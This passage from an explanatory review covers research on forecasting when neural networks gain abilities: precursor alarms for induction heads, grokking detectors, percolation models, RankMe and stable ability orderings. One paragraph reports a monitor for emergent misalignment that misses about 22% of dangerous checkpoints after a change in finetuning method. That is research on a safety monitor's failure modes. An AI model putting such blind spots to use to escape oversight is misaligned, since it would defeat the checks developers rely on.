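Howe then held the rule fixed and tested it on models with new settings. In two tests, the rule predicted that the event would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. A third test used a different rule, which Howe adopted after finding that the delay depends on the training settings.

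| What changed | Forecast interval | Events inside it | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model and less repetition | alarm + 825 to 1,125 steps | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A new artificial language | alarm + 825 to 1,125 steps | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A new learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 | none |

The first two results are strong for such a precise forecast. Howe had set a pass mark of seven out of ten for the first, and had thought the fixed delay was the part most likely to fail.

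It failed when Howe changed the speed of training. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A typical gap of 975 steps would become more than 2,200, well outside the interval. The earlier tests had succeeded because the two changes in them had little effect on how long the ability took to appear.

Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to the event (range 73.9% to 89.8%), so the event comes at about 1.19 times the alarm step. The ratio is plausibly stable because slower training stretches every stage by a similar factor, but this doesn't explain its value. Howe hypothesizes that competition between different things the model could learn may be involved.

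The ratio applies to more settings but gives a less precise prediction. For an alarm at step 5,500, the fixed delay gives an interval from 6,325 to 6,625, and the ratio gives one from 6,105 to 7,480. The second interval is almost 1,400 steps wide, not much narrower than the full range of the original 30 runs. It also covers nearly the whole range of ratios seen in the 80 runs, so predicting five out of five runs correctly was not a demanding test. The ratio is most useful when the training speed is new and there are no earlier seeds. A developer who has trained many seeds with the same settings would do better with the fixed delay.

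Other abilities may not have a constant ratio at all, as the proportionally longer leads in Xu's slower grokking runs suggest.

### When the precursor is useful for something else

The original language produced no false alarms because it was so simple. The current token usually contained all the information useful for predicting the next one, so a previous-token head was useful only for induction. Howe therefore designed a language in which the next token depended on both the current token and the one before it. In this language, a previous-token head improved the model's predictions whether or not the model could develop induction.

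In this language, the alarm went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. Howe had predicted this failure. Attention to the previous word is also useful in ordinary text, so the same problem is likely in real language models.

Howe fixed the alarm by requiring a second signal, a small improvement in copying repeated text at the same evaluation. The copying signal alone also set off false alarms in two out of ten runs, so neither signal was reliable by itself. Combined, they set off no false alarms in ten blocked runs of either language. The combined alarm also perfectly ranked the ten runs of the new language that developed induction, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

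With this fix, the alarm depends partly on the model's behaviour. It can go off only after the model has begun to copy slightly better, so it requires a test sensitive enough to detect that small improvement.

### What public checkpoints can show

Evidence from larger models supports the order of events but not the forecasts of when the ability will appear. Howe examined five Pythia models and two generations of OLMo, and in all of them the previous-token head formed before the ability. In Pythia, for example, the head's score was already 0.37 after 1.07 billion training tokens, while the advantage from repetition was only 0.02. At the next checkpoint, that advantage was 9.7.

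Some OLMo checkpoints also fall between the two changes. A first-generation model had a score of 0.43 at 8 billion tokens but did not pass the threshold for the ability until 12 billion. A second-generation model had the head but no sign of the ability at 1 billion tokens, and had both by the next checkpoint Howe examined, at 21 billion. With checkpoints this far apart, the head could have preceded the ability by anything from a few steps to most of the interval.

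All five Pythia models gained the ability between the same two checkpoints, so they could not be used to test whether the alarm ranks runs correctly. Howe says that public collections have only one run for each configuration, but *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten seeds per model size. Those seeds could help test rankings for abilities that appear later in training. For induction, the problem is that no public checkpoint falls within the period of rapid change.

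The smallest Pythia model later lost much of its induction ability, with its induction score falling from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. A correct forecast that an ability will appear therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished model will have it.

### Grokking detectors that did not transfer

Howe had developed the scoring method on 466 grokking runs with modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. The total size of the weights, or weight norm, was an obvious signal to try.

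In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained in the ordinary way on modular addition grokked when their weight norm had fallen to nearly the same value, which varied by only 1% to 2% over a twofold range of training-set sizes. But the networks still grokked when the norm was held at other levels throughout training. Over a moderate range of norms, the time to grokking was proportional to e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the chosen norm divided by its usual value at grokking. Holding the norm 10% above that value roughly doubled the time to grokking. An alarm set to the usual norm can therefore work in ordinary training, but it would miss grokking in a network whose norm stays higher.

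Howe found this kind of failure on handwritten digits. With training unchanged, a forecaster that combined several signals warned of grokking a median of 10,400 steps ahead, or 60% of the delay, on seeds not used to fit it. When the experimenter interfered with training, the norm alarm's median lead fell to zero and the combined forecaster also failed. The forecaster had relied on the norm and related signals to avoid false alarms, and the intervention had changed how those signals related to grokking.

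A simpler probe of the network's representations still warned 4,400 to 16,400 steps ahead, but was prone to false alarms in other experiments. Howe got better results by combining the probe with a range of norms in which earlier experiments had shown that generalisation was possible. The combination gave a median warning of 12,400 steps on the altered runs and missed no events. Knowledge of what affects grokking carried over to the new conditions better than a threshold fitted to old runs.

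Other grokking detectors failed outright:

- Thresholds fitted to arithmetic did not work on handwritten digits, and thresholds fitted to digits did not work on arithmetic.
- On arithmetic, no detector could keep false alarms to 5%, because some blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before they grokked.
- A probe that needed no labels gave a warning of 34,200 steps in validation, then raised false alarms on new blocked runs. It had mostly been detecting the experimenter's intervention.

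Nghiem and colleagues had the same problem with their monitor for emergent misalignment, which they had calibrated on finetuning with small adapters. When they applied it to finetuning that changed all the weights, it still ranked checkpoints well, but at the old threshold it missed about 22% of the dangerous ones. The old calibration no longer fitted because the internal drift levelled off within 10 steps, whereas with an adapter it had built up over about 60.

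### How far the forecast reaches

Dated forecasts with measured coverage exist for only one ability, in small transformers trained on artificial languages. Researchers already knew that induction heads depend on previous-token heads, but Howe acknowledges that most abilities that worry developers have no known precursor. Developers also usually train a frontier model only once, so they lack the multiple seeds needed to calibrate an interval and the blocked runs needed to measure false alarms.

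Howe, an independent researcher, is the study's only author. Howe recorded the rules and predictions in a public code repository before running the tests, which makes them harder to adjust afterwards, but no outside body held the plan. No independent replication appears to have been published, though one should be affordable because Howe released the code and data and did all the training on a single consumer graphics card.

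## Are some changes sudden on the inside as well?

Since training moves the weights in small steps, some number computed from them will always change smoothly, even when the network's behaviour changes suddenly. The structure that produces an ability may not form gradually, however. In several cases it seems to appear about as abruptly as the ability, though the checkpoints are often too far apart to be sure.

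### A smooth number always exists

A researcher who chooses a measure after seeing the run can make it look as good as they like. The smallest Pythia model has 14 million weights, and each run has 154 checkpoints. Consider a weighted sum of the weights,

m(w) = Σ cᵢwᵢ.

The researcher can choose 14 million coefficients cᵢ but has to satisfy only 154 conditions, one for each checkpoint. So, except in very special cases, some choice of coefficients makes m rise in a straight line from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the checkpoint where the ability appears. This measure is worthless despite being perfectly smooth, starting early and dating the event exactly, because the researcher could choose coefficients to fit any other date just as well, and m would mean nothing in a run with a different seed.

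Researchers searching for progress measures therefore make a real claim only if they choose the measure beforehand and it then passes the causal and predictive tests. That claim could be false, because every number that tracks the mechanism might change as abruptly as the behaviour does.

A similar objection applies to scores computed from a model's outputs. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* that anyone can define a continuous metric for a task, but a metric that ignores the task's structure is unlikely to measure progress. Their example is token edit distance. For the sum 10 + 11, the answers 22 and 11 get the same score because each has one wrong digit, although 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10.

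### Steady causes and sudden structure

Physicists distinguish between control parameters and order parameters. A control parameter is something the experimenter varies, such as the temperature of water. An order parameter measures the structure that forms in response, such as how regularly the molecules are arranged. If the temperature falls steadily, the crystalline order stays near zero until the water freezes.

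Lubana and colleagues apply this distinction to neural networks using percolation, the study of how scattered links join up into large connected clusters. Suppose there are E entities, such as "lawyer", and K properties, such as "stoic". Links between entities and properties appear at random, and two items belong to the same cluster if any chain of links connects them. A large cluster forms once the number of links passes about √(E × K). With 1,000 entities and 1,000 properties, this threshold is 1,000 links out of a million possible ones. The standard theory of large random graphs gives:

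| Number of links | Share of items in the largest cluster |
|---|---|
| 500 | almost none |
| 900 | very few |
| 1,200 | 31% |
| 1,500 | 58% |
| 2,000 | 80% |

At 2,000 links, only 0.2% of the possible pairs have a direct link, but chains of links connect about 63% of them.

Lubana and colleagues think that a language model generalises in a similar way. If the training text describes a man as walking and as stoic, and a lawyer as walking, the model can infer that a lawyer might be stoic too. Training adds such pairs steadily, and the model should start to handle unseen pairs once enough of the seen ones connect. The number of steps this takes should grow with √(E × K), so four times as many properties should double the number of steps.

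They tested this by training a transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. Within about 100 steps, the model's sentences were grammatical. At around step 1,000, it went from almost never combining subjects, verbs and objects correctly to almost always doing so. Its accuracy with descriptive properties stayed just above the chance level of 10% until about step 10,000, then began to improve, reaching 30% to 35%, compared with the 20% at most that it could have reached by memorising the pairs in the training text.

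When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, the start of this last improvement shifted roughly in proportion to the square root of that number, as the theory predicts. The theory was less accurate on another task, unscrambling sentences, where the time before the improvement grew with the number of properties to the power of 3/2, and closer to the square of that number when there were more entities. They have no explanation for this yet.

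The number of links seen so far grows smoothly and helps predict when the ability will appear, but it isn't a progress measure. It describes the training data and would grow the same way if the network's weights never changed. The order parameters in this experiment, such as the share of grammatical sentences, come from the model's outputs, so they aren't progress measures either.

But percolation theory does contain something like a precursor. Below the threshold, the cluster around a randomly chosen item has on average 1/(1 − c) members, where c is the number of links divided by the threshold. This average is 2 halfway to the threshold, 10 at 90% of the way and 20 at 95%. Its reciprocal falls linearly to zero, as 1/w did in the simplified parity network. A transformer might have an internal counterpart to this number, perhaps in how similarly it represents entities of the same class, but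 the experiment does not establish one.

Percolation is also a fairly gentle transition, since the largest cluster grows continuously from nothing once the links pass the threshold. A harsher kind occurs when two complete solutions compete. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* describes this using a Bayesian theory of learning, which gives each solution a cost after n training examples of approximately

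nL + λ ln n,

where L is the solution's loss and λ is its local learning coefficient. The solution with the lower cost is more probable, and the difference between the costs is the logarithm of the odds. A simple solution with a higher loss wins at first, because its λ is smaller, but as n grows the loss matters more.

Suppose the complex solution's loss is 0.01 lower than the simple solution's and its λ is 20 higher. After 18,800 examples, the odds are about 6,800 to 1 in favour of the simple solution. They are roughly even after 19,800, and about 9,400 to 1 in favour of the complex solution after 20,800. The logarithm of the odds changes steadily throughout, but it depends on the loss and complexity of a solution the network hasn't reached, so it may not be possible to predict the shift from the network's current weights.

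This theory describes probabilities over all possible settings of the weights. A real training run has only one setting at a time and must move between the solutions in small steps. The theory therefore shows how a change could come without a useful internal warning, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Attention patterns that appear between checkpoints

In Pythia, the training step at which an ability appeared varied with the random seed, but Baherwani and colleagues found that attention patterns changed between the same two checkpoints as the ability. They saw this when models repeated a number sequence, completed a word that had occurred earlier, continued a numbered list, or picked the right name in a sentence about two people. In the last task, for example, one attention head shifted most of its attention from "John", the wrong answer, to "Mary".

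Copying the later checkpoint's attention patterns into the earlier one, a test known as patching, restored most of the ability. The copied patterns came from the 16 heads that most raised the probability of the right token when copied one at a time. Copying fewer heads recovered less, so the ability depended on several heads at once.

Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the final test, so part of the recovery may be specific to that prompt. They checked this on the repetition task in the 410-million-parameter model. On average, two different prompts shared 6 of their 16 most effective heads, nearly five times as many as random selection would give.

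The patching result is usually taken as evidence that attention is important, but it also suggests some hidden progress. The earlier checkpoint supplied everything except the attention patterns, including the information that the heads passed on and the later layers that used it. Much of the mechanism was therefore already working before the ability appeared. Patching the same patterns into still earlier checkpoints would show how long it had been working.

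The evidence that attention itself changed abruptly is weaker, because most of the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. At Pythia's batch size, that is about 2.1 billion tokens, nearly as long as the roughly 2.5 billion tokens over which induction heads formed in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. The data show that these changes took up less than 1% of a 143,000-step run, but not whether attention changed before the output within that time.

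Baherwani and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on an artificial task in which each of 16 output bits depended on whether the number of 1s among three particular input bits was even or odd. The loss fell in separate jumps, each corresponding to one output bit. During one jump, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, the attention of two heads narrowed to the relevant inputs as the loss on that bit fell. The entropy of the heads' attention, which is high when a head spreads its attention evenly, did not obviously change before the loss fell.

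Gopalani and Hu, by contrast, saw attention to the correct positions rise while the loss was still on a plateau. Their task was different, but so was their measure, and the choice of measure can matter a great deal. A head first gives every token a score, then uses a softmax to turn the scores into attention weights. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, the relevant one has a score of s, and all the others have a score of 0:

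| Score s | Attention to the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 6 | 29% |
| 8 | 75% |
| 10 | 96% |

If the score rises steadily, the attention barely changes at first and then shoots up, so a plot of the attention weights will show a sudden change even though a plot of the scores shows a gradual one. In practice, the score may also grow slowly at first, because its gradient is roughly proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the attention the token receives.

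This could help explain why longer texts make learning more abrupt, since each token starts with a smaller share of the attention. In another artificial task, the model had to work out each cell in a row from three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Baherwani and colleagues found that longer rows lengthened the plateau, and that with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When they biased the attention towards the correct cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every row length.

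More closely spaced checkpoints in Pythia suggest that a steady cause can produce a sharp internal change. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) retrained four small Pythia models through the period in which induction heads form. They estimated how strongly each training example contributed to the heads, and grouped the examples into intervals of 100 steps. The most influential examples were often highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. Removing these examples delayed the formation of the heads, and repeating them sped it up.

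These examples were spread evenly over the steps Chen and colleagues studied, but the heads' scores rose sharply. Influential examples from earlier or later in training also worked when they were moved into the critical window, and the heads kept developing even when 95% of the examples in that window had no effect on the weights. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads form by "steady accumulation" until training reaches a threshold. That fits the idea of a control parameter and an order parameter, but they did not identify anything inside the model that accumulates.

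One attempt to find such a quantity failed. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) used 22 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models to study a weight pattern that distinguishes previous-token heads in finished models. If the pattern developed early, it should have distinguished the future head before that head started to work. But at step 512, when it was already forming, the head ranked in the bottom 4% of heads on this measure. By step 1,000 it was in the top 10%. The test was preregistered, so the negative result deserves some weight, but it rules out only one kind of precursor, and the checkpoints were again far apart.

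Researchers can also miss gradual progress by looking at the wrong heads. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with about a billion parameters, and found that heads which are prominent early on may later fade. In one model, OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at formation scored 165 and 156 for selectivity, but ended training at 3 and 1. Someone who identified the important heads in the finished model and traced them backwards would have overlooked both. (The same study found that induction heads led by one or two checkpoints and previous-token heads by none.)

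### Two clusters of runs

Changes between model sizes raise a different problem, because the quantity that changes smoothly may not be a property of any single model. The 200 addition networks that Zhao and colleagues trained at each size often split into a cluster of successes and a cluster of failures. So did another 250 at each size that were trained to count from one number to another. These trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to continue to 60.

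Exact-match marking could create such clusters artificially, for the same reasons it exaggerates jumps. Zhao and colleagues therefore averaged the highest token loss in each answer over the test questions. This score changes continuously as the model's probabilities change, but the runs still clustered, most clearly at sizes where successes and failures were both common.

They looked for the same effect in larger models, using Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. Since pretraining dozens of copies would cost too much, they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of a finished model with random weights. They then trained it further on a mixture of news articles and MMLU questions, with 80 different random replacements for each mixture. The results for the 500-million-parameter model were:

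| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | near 0% in most runs |
| 10% | near 0% in one cluster, 25% or more in the other |
| over 20% | around 25% or more in every run |

Guessing would score 25%, so a run near 0% was failing to give a valid answer. The clusters therefore mainly separate runs that had relearned the answer format from runs that had not, and are little evidence of how much the models knew. Replacing only the top of a trained model also leaves out most of the variation between full pretraining runs. But the scoring method did not create the clusters, because with 10% MMLU questions the distribution of loss across runs also had more than one peak, which would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). The loss on general text had a single peak. At the same 10% share, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored roughly 25% or higher in every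 run.

The share of addition runs that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size, but this share describes a population of runs. If half the runs succeed at a certain size, no individual network has half the ability. The share can't be calculated from one network's weights, so the only way to estimate it is to train many networks. With 200 runs, the standard error of a share near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points, but with ten it is about 16.

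The share of successes therefore can't serve as a progress measure, though each run might still show an early sign of which cluster it will join. Zhao and colleagues compared finished models, so they could not look for one.

An experiment on English grammar shows how averaging scores across networks can mislead. The networks turned statements into questions, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network could follow the grammatical rule or use a shortcut that moves the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". Both rules fitted the training questions, but only the grammatical one fitted the test questions. Across 80 seeds, networks with three layers mostly scored around 70%. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. An average of 70% could therefore mean that every network gets 70% of the questions right, or that 70% of the networks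 get every question right and the rest get none right. These two results would need different explanations.

The chance of success does not always rise with network size. In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks became wider, because fewer runs succeeded at intermediate widths. Among the successful runs, accuracy kept improving with width.

One change in the population was abrupt in the addition task. The smallest networks all failed to handle longer numbers, and the two clusters appeared as soon as the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity the task requires. A successful algorithm may need a certain number of layers, just as the usual induction circuit needs two. The minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone who trained one network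 per size would probably have overestimated it.

Even this change may look more gradual on a finer scale. Going from two layers to three increases the depth by half, and going from one head to two doubles the width. Layers and heads come in whole numbers, so there are no intermediate sizes to test.

### Small jumps under a smooth loss

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that abrupt changes happen throughout training but that averaging the loss over many examples hides them. Splitting the loss by example helps, but one example may depend on several skills learned at different times. Their method, POLCA, therefore also splits each example's loss by the direction in which the weights move.

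For a direction b, the main part of the calculation is

change in loss along b ≈ (slope of the loss along b) × (distance moved along b).

POLCA adds a correction for curvature, which makes little difference in practice. Suppose the loss on one example has a slope of −2 along one direction and 1 along another. Moving the weights by 0.03 along the first lowers the loss by 0.06, and moving them by 0.05 along the second raises it by 0.05. The total loss falls by only 0.01, which hides the two larger changes.

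Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the overall loss curved most steeply, and discarded those along which it did not fall over the whole run. For each remaining direction, they grouped output tokens whose losses along it changed in similar ways. They tested this method, called POLCA, on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss separated the hundreds from the tens and units, but did not isolate the digits that needed a carry. In the best such group, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group.

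They also looked for breakthroughs after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off, and found them in 35.5% of the POLCA groups and in none of the groups based on ordinary loss. With random directions, the figure was only 3.1%, so the choice of direction mattered.

These percentages are weak evidence that the changes were sudden. The test finds the point where each curve bends most sharply, and counts a breakthrough as hidden if that point comes after step 1,000 on average. Even a gentle curve has such a point, so the test measures when a change happened but not how abrupt it was. The evidence for abruptness comes from the plotted curves, some of which drop quickly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stays smooth.

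In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups with recognisable grammatical roles, such as the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. For some pairs of similar constructions, the model got better at one while getting worse at the other. The improvements were generally larger, so the overall loss kept falling.

If these results hold more widely, a smooth internal measure is weaker evidence of gradual learning than it appears. A measure that averages over many heads, frequencies or examples could rise steadily even if each part formed in a jump. Measuring each part separately would help distinguish gradual learning from a series of jumps, but only with closely spaced checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues calculated their curves every few steps for the addition model and every 200 steps for the Wikipedia model, and they warn that checkpoints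 this frequent may not be feasible for larger models.

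## How could the approach be tested across model sizes and tasks?

To test the approach properly, researchers would choose a progress measure and an alarm level using small models, then apply both unchanged to larger models and new tasks. No published study appears to have done all of this. Two projects from 2026 cover many sizes and tasks, and both found broad patterns that hold across models, but neither shows that an internal measure can predict when a larger model will gain a particular ability.

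### Three routes to larger models

Nanda and colleagues describe three ways progress measures could help with large models, though their own measures apply only to small networks on a single task.

The most ambitious approach suggested in "Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" is to explain large models as thoroughly as the paper explains a network trained on modular addition, and to use the parts of each mechanism as progress measures. According to the paper, it is unclear whether interpretability will get that far, or whether people could understand every sophisticated behaviour even in principle.

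A more modest approach is to understand small models fully and look for fragments of the same mechanisms in large ones. Nanda and colleagues find this relatively plausible because Olsson and colleagues had already studied in-context learning in medium-sized models by analogy with small ones.

Researchers might also find progress measures for a large model without understanding how it works. Automated tools could identify structures that precede an ability even if nobody can interpret them, or a general measure could work across tasks. Nanda and colleagues suggest developing general measures on many small networks with known mechanisms, where researchers can check what a measure responds to.

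Since nobody can yet explain most of a large model's behaviour, tests have to use general measures or borrow specific ones from small models. A borrowed measure must be defined so that it applies at every model size. Individual attention heads don't correspond between models of different sizes, but the highest previous-token score among the early heads can be computed for any transformer. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe used a score of this kind with the same alarm level, 0.10, in two-layer transformers and in the public OLMo models.

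Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely in larger models, because they have more heads. Suppose each head has a 1% chance of passing the alarm level for some irrelevant reason, independently of the others. At least one head will pass it in about 15% of models with 16 heads and 98% of models with 384. Researchers therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate at every model size, even if the alarm level stays the same.

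### General measures on eight tasks

In *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, Billa (2026) tracked five general measures in transformers that learned eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting, addition and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty. The first version of the study used five model sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million parameters. A revised version added a sixth, with 151 million, and trained every size with three seeds.

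The most promising measure was RankMe, which estimates how many independent directions a layer's activations use on examples of one task. If σᵢ is the share of the total that belongs to direction i, then

RankMe = exp(−Σ σᵢ ln σᵢ).

Two equally strong directions give a RankMe of 2, while two with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

RankMe collapsed in roughly the first 200 steps for every task and model size, then partly recovered. For modular arithmetic, it fell to about 2 at every model size, which Billa attributes to the two dimensions needed to represent a circle. For sorting and multiplication, the lowest value was higher in larger models. A RankMe level chosen on a small model could therefore mean the same thing in larger models for modular arithmetic, but not for sorting.

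In the first version, Billa compared when RankMe and accuracy changed. On hard tasks, those that took more than 1,000 steps to learn, RankMe changed first in every case at the two smallest model sizes and in 75% of cases at the next two. The local learning coefficient changed at the same time as accuracy in 23 of 24 cases and after it in the other.

The revised version instead tests whether RankMe reached its lowest point before the model learned the task, which it did in all 54 combinations of hard task, size and seed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the collapse comes early and hard tasks take thousands of steps to learn. A rule that gave a warning at step 500 of every run would probably have done as well.

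The result also depends on how one dates the ability. Billa tried several definitions based on the log-probability of the right answer, and counted how often RankMe reached its lowest point first on hard tasks:

| Parameters | Log-probability halfway to its final value | Log-probability three-quarters of the way | Accuracy of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 89% | 100% | 100% |
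| 7.4 million | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 25.2 million | 33% | 89% | 89% |
| 85 million | 22% | 78% | 89% |

At the halfway point, accuracy was still only 0% to 15%, so Billa reasonably prefers definitions that require the model to do the task. But the halfway column also shows that in the larger models, log-probability had usually made half of its improvement before RankMe reached its lowest point. Someone watching the model's outputs closely might have noticed progress sooner than someone watching RankMe. (One can identify the halfway point only after training, so log-probability would need a fixed alarm level too.)

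RankMe was poor at predicting which task a model would learn first. Its early values put an easy task and a hard task in the right order 88% of the time, but the task descriptions alone would have been enough for that. For pairs of easy tasks, it was right 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A harder test uses pairs of tasks that models of different sizes learn in different orders. At the middle level of difficulty, for example, the smallest model learned addition at step 6,000 and modular arithmetic at step 16,000, while the 85-million-parameter model learned modular arithmetic at step 4,500 and addition at step 5,500. RankMe predicted the direction of such changes only 26% of the time.

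Billa then computed RankMe for Pythia models on seven sets of prompts, which covered skills such as grammar, arithmetic and factual recall, and the early collapse appeared again. The order of the seven sets by RankMe was also almost the same in the 160-million and 2.8-billion-parameter models, with a rank correlation above 0.92 at 71 of 72 shared checkpoints. Billa predicts that a larger model's RankMe curve could be forecast from a model with a hundredth of the parameters, and has confirmed this for a model 17.5 times smaller.

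However, a measure that behaves so similarly in both models can't easily explain why the larger one has more abilities. RankMe also didn't consistently change before individual abilities emerged during training. It lagged behind behaviour in the 160-million-parameter model and gave mixed results at 410 million. At 2.8 billion, it showed no distinctive change around step 65,000, when the model's arithmetic changed. Billa suggests that RankMe may need prompts that resemble the training data. Some prompt sets also had as few as 16 examples.

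The revised version reports that one hard ability appeared about 49,000 steps after the collapse in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Because the collapse occurs near the start of training, this gap mostly reflects how late the ability appeared.

Billa also froze one layer of the smallest model for the first 1,000 steps. With one seed, freezing the output layer delayed success on the hardest addition task by 14,000 steps, and freezing the input layer brought it forward by 8,000. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed it. The experiment therefore gives no reliable evidence that the collapse helps produce the abilities.

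### A stable order of abilities

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for regularities in much larger models. They followed public models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through up to a trillion training tokens. Of their 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combined simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

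An ability counted as having appeared at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%. Across 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation between the orders in which abilities appeared was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. Copying came early, followed by simple changes to words, then translation, then harder reasoning. In 54 of 76 cases, the ability to do a combined task appeared no earlier than the abilities to do the simple tasks it was built from. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in three before both.

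The order was much less stable when Liu and colleagues treated an ability as acquired once a model reached half of its own best score. The average correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair of models it was below 0.1. They suggest that weak models are counted as having abilities they lack under this definition, since a model whose best accuracy is 4% would qualify at 2%.

The difference may also arise because Liu and colleagues put every task that a model never learned in joint last place, which can raise the correlation considerably. If two models learn the same 60 of 90 tasks in unrelated orders, and the other 30 are tied for last, the rank correlation will still be about 0.69. Correlating only the tasks that both models learned would show how much of the agreement comes from the order in which they learned them.

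Liu and colleagues also linked the order in which abilities appear in the models' behaviour to their internal activations. For each task, they averaged the model's activations at the point where it starts its answer. They then left out one combined task at a time and predicted its accuracy curve from those of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar activations. The average squared correlation between predicted and actual curves ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models.

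A squared correlation compares only the shapes of two curves, so a prediction that is always half the true accuracy scores a perfect 1. The average error, which is more informative, ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points. When the predictions for Pythia-410M used only simple tasks, the squared correlation rose from 0.68 to 0.72, even though the average error grew from about 20 points to 30. Using only simple tasks increased the error for every model, by 13.5 points on average.

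These predictions are not advance forecasts, because the method uses the other tasks' accuracy over the same period and takes activations only from prompts the model answered correctly, so the model must already have the ability. Liu and colleagues left out tasks on which accuracy hardly changed, mostly ones that involved reversing words. Models usually failed those tasks throughout, so the study didn't test whether the method would wrongly predict improvement on them. The checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, which is too far to show how sudden each change was.

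### An illustrative test

As a hypothetical example of a fuller test, suppose researchers train transformers with 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 million parameters on a mixture of six tasks. They know the mechanisms for continuing repeated text and for modular addition, but not for sorting, matching brackets, multiplication or translating commands into actions.

| | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 1 and 4 million | 16, 64 and 256 million |
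| Tasks examined | all except multiplication and commands | all six |
| Ordinary runs per size | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with three tasks left out, per size | 40 | 40 |
| Purpose | choose measures, alarm levels and forecast intervals | apply them unchanged |

The ordinary runs at each size differ only in their seeds. There are 20 ways to leave out three of the six tasks, so 40 runs can cover each combination twice, with each task blocked in 20 runs. For repeated text, leaving out the task means removing the repeats. These runs also test whether an alarm for sorting goes off merely because the network is learning multiplication. A few more blocked runs should make the precursor useful for another purpose, because this made Howe's simplest alarm fail.

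For repeated text, the measure is attention to the previous token. For modular addition, it is the share of neural activity that depends only on the sum. The other four tasks share a general measure, such as how well the last layer separates examples with different answers. This general measure is chosen without using the multiplication and command tasks, so those two test whether it carries over to new tasks as well as new model sizes.

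The researchers compute each measure every 50 steps to catch short lead times. They do this while the model trains, so they don't have to store thousands of copies of the weights.

The test compares each forecast with others that are easier to compute and follow the same rules. Three of these each use a fixed level of one measure, either the overall loss, the loss on that task, or the probability of the right answer. A fourth extrapolates from smaller models to predict when the ability will appear. A fifth uses the order in which abilities usually appear, so if sorting usually follows bracket matching, success at bracket matching counts as a warning for sorting.

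Researchers can test whether the precursor causes the ability by changing the precursor directly. Baherwani and colleagues sped up learning by biasing attention towards the relevant inputs. For repeated text, researchers could bias some early heads towards the previous token in one group of runs and towards a random earlier token in another. If the precursor matters, the ability should appear sooner in the first group than in the second, and penalizing attention to the previous token in a third group should delay or prevent it.

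An experiment needs to prevent the precursor from forming, to test whether the ability depends on it, and separately to block the ability, to test whether the measure falsely predicts it. Interventions are harder when the mechanism is unknown, because there is no obvious component to change. Researchers could add a term to the training loss that rewards a higher value of the general measure, but the network might raise that value without developing anything useful.

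These tests need a modest amount of compute. Training a 256-million-parameter model on 5 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 21 hours on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 60 runs take about 1,300 hours. Measurement can take more compute than training. Billa's experiments used about 231 GPU-hours, including 146 on probes and about 10 on training the small transformers.

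### How many blocked runs are enough?

If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance that n independent blocked runs produce no false alarms is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Howe reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, using alarms suited to each language. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 8.7%. To show that it is below 5%, researchers need 59 blocked runs without a false alarm, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. If one run produces a false alarm, they need 93 in total. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 runs without a false alarm.

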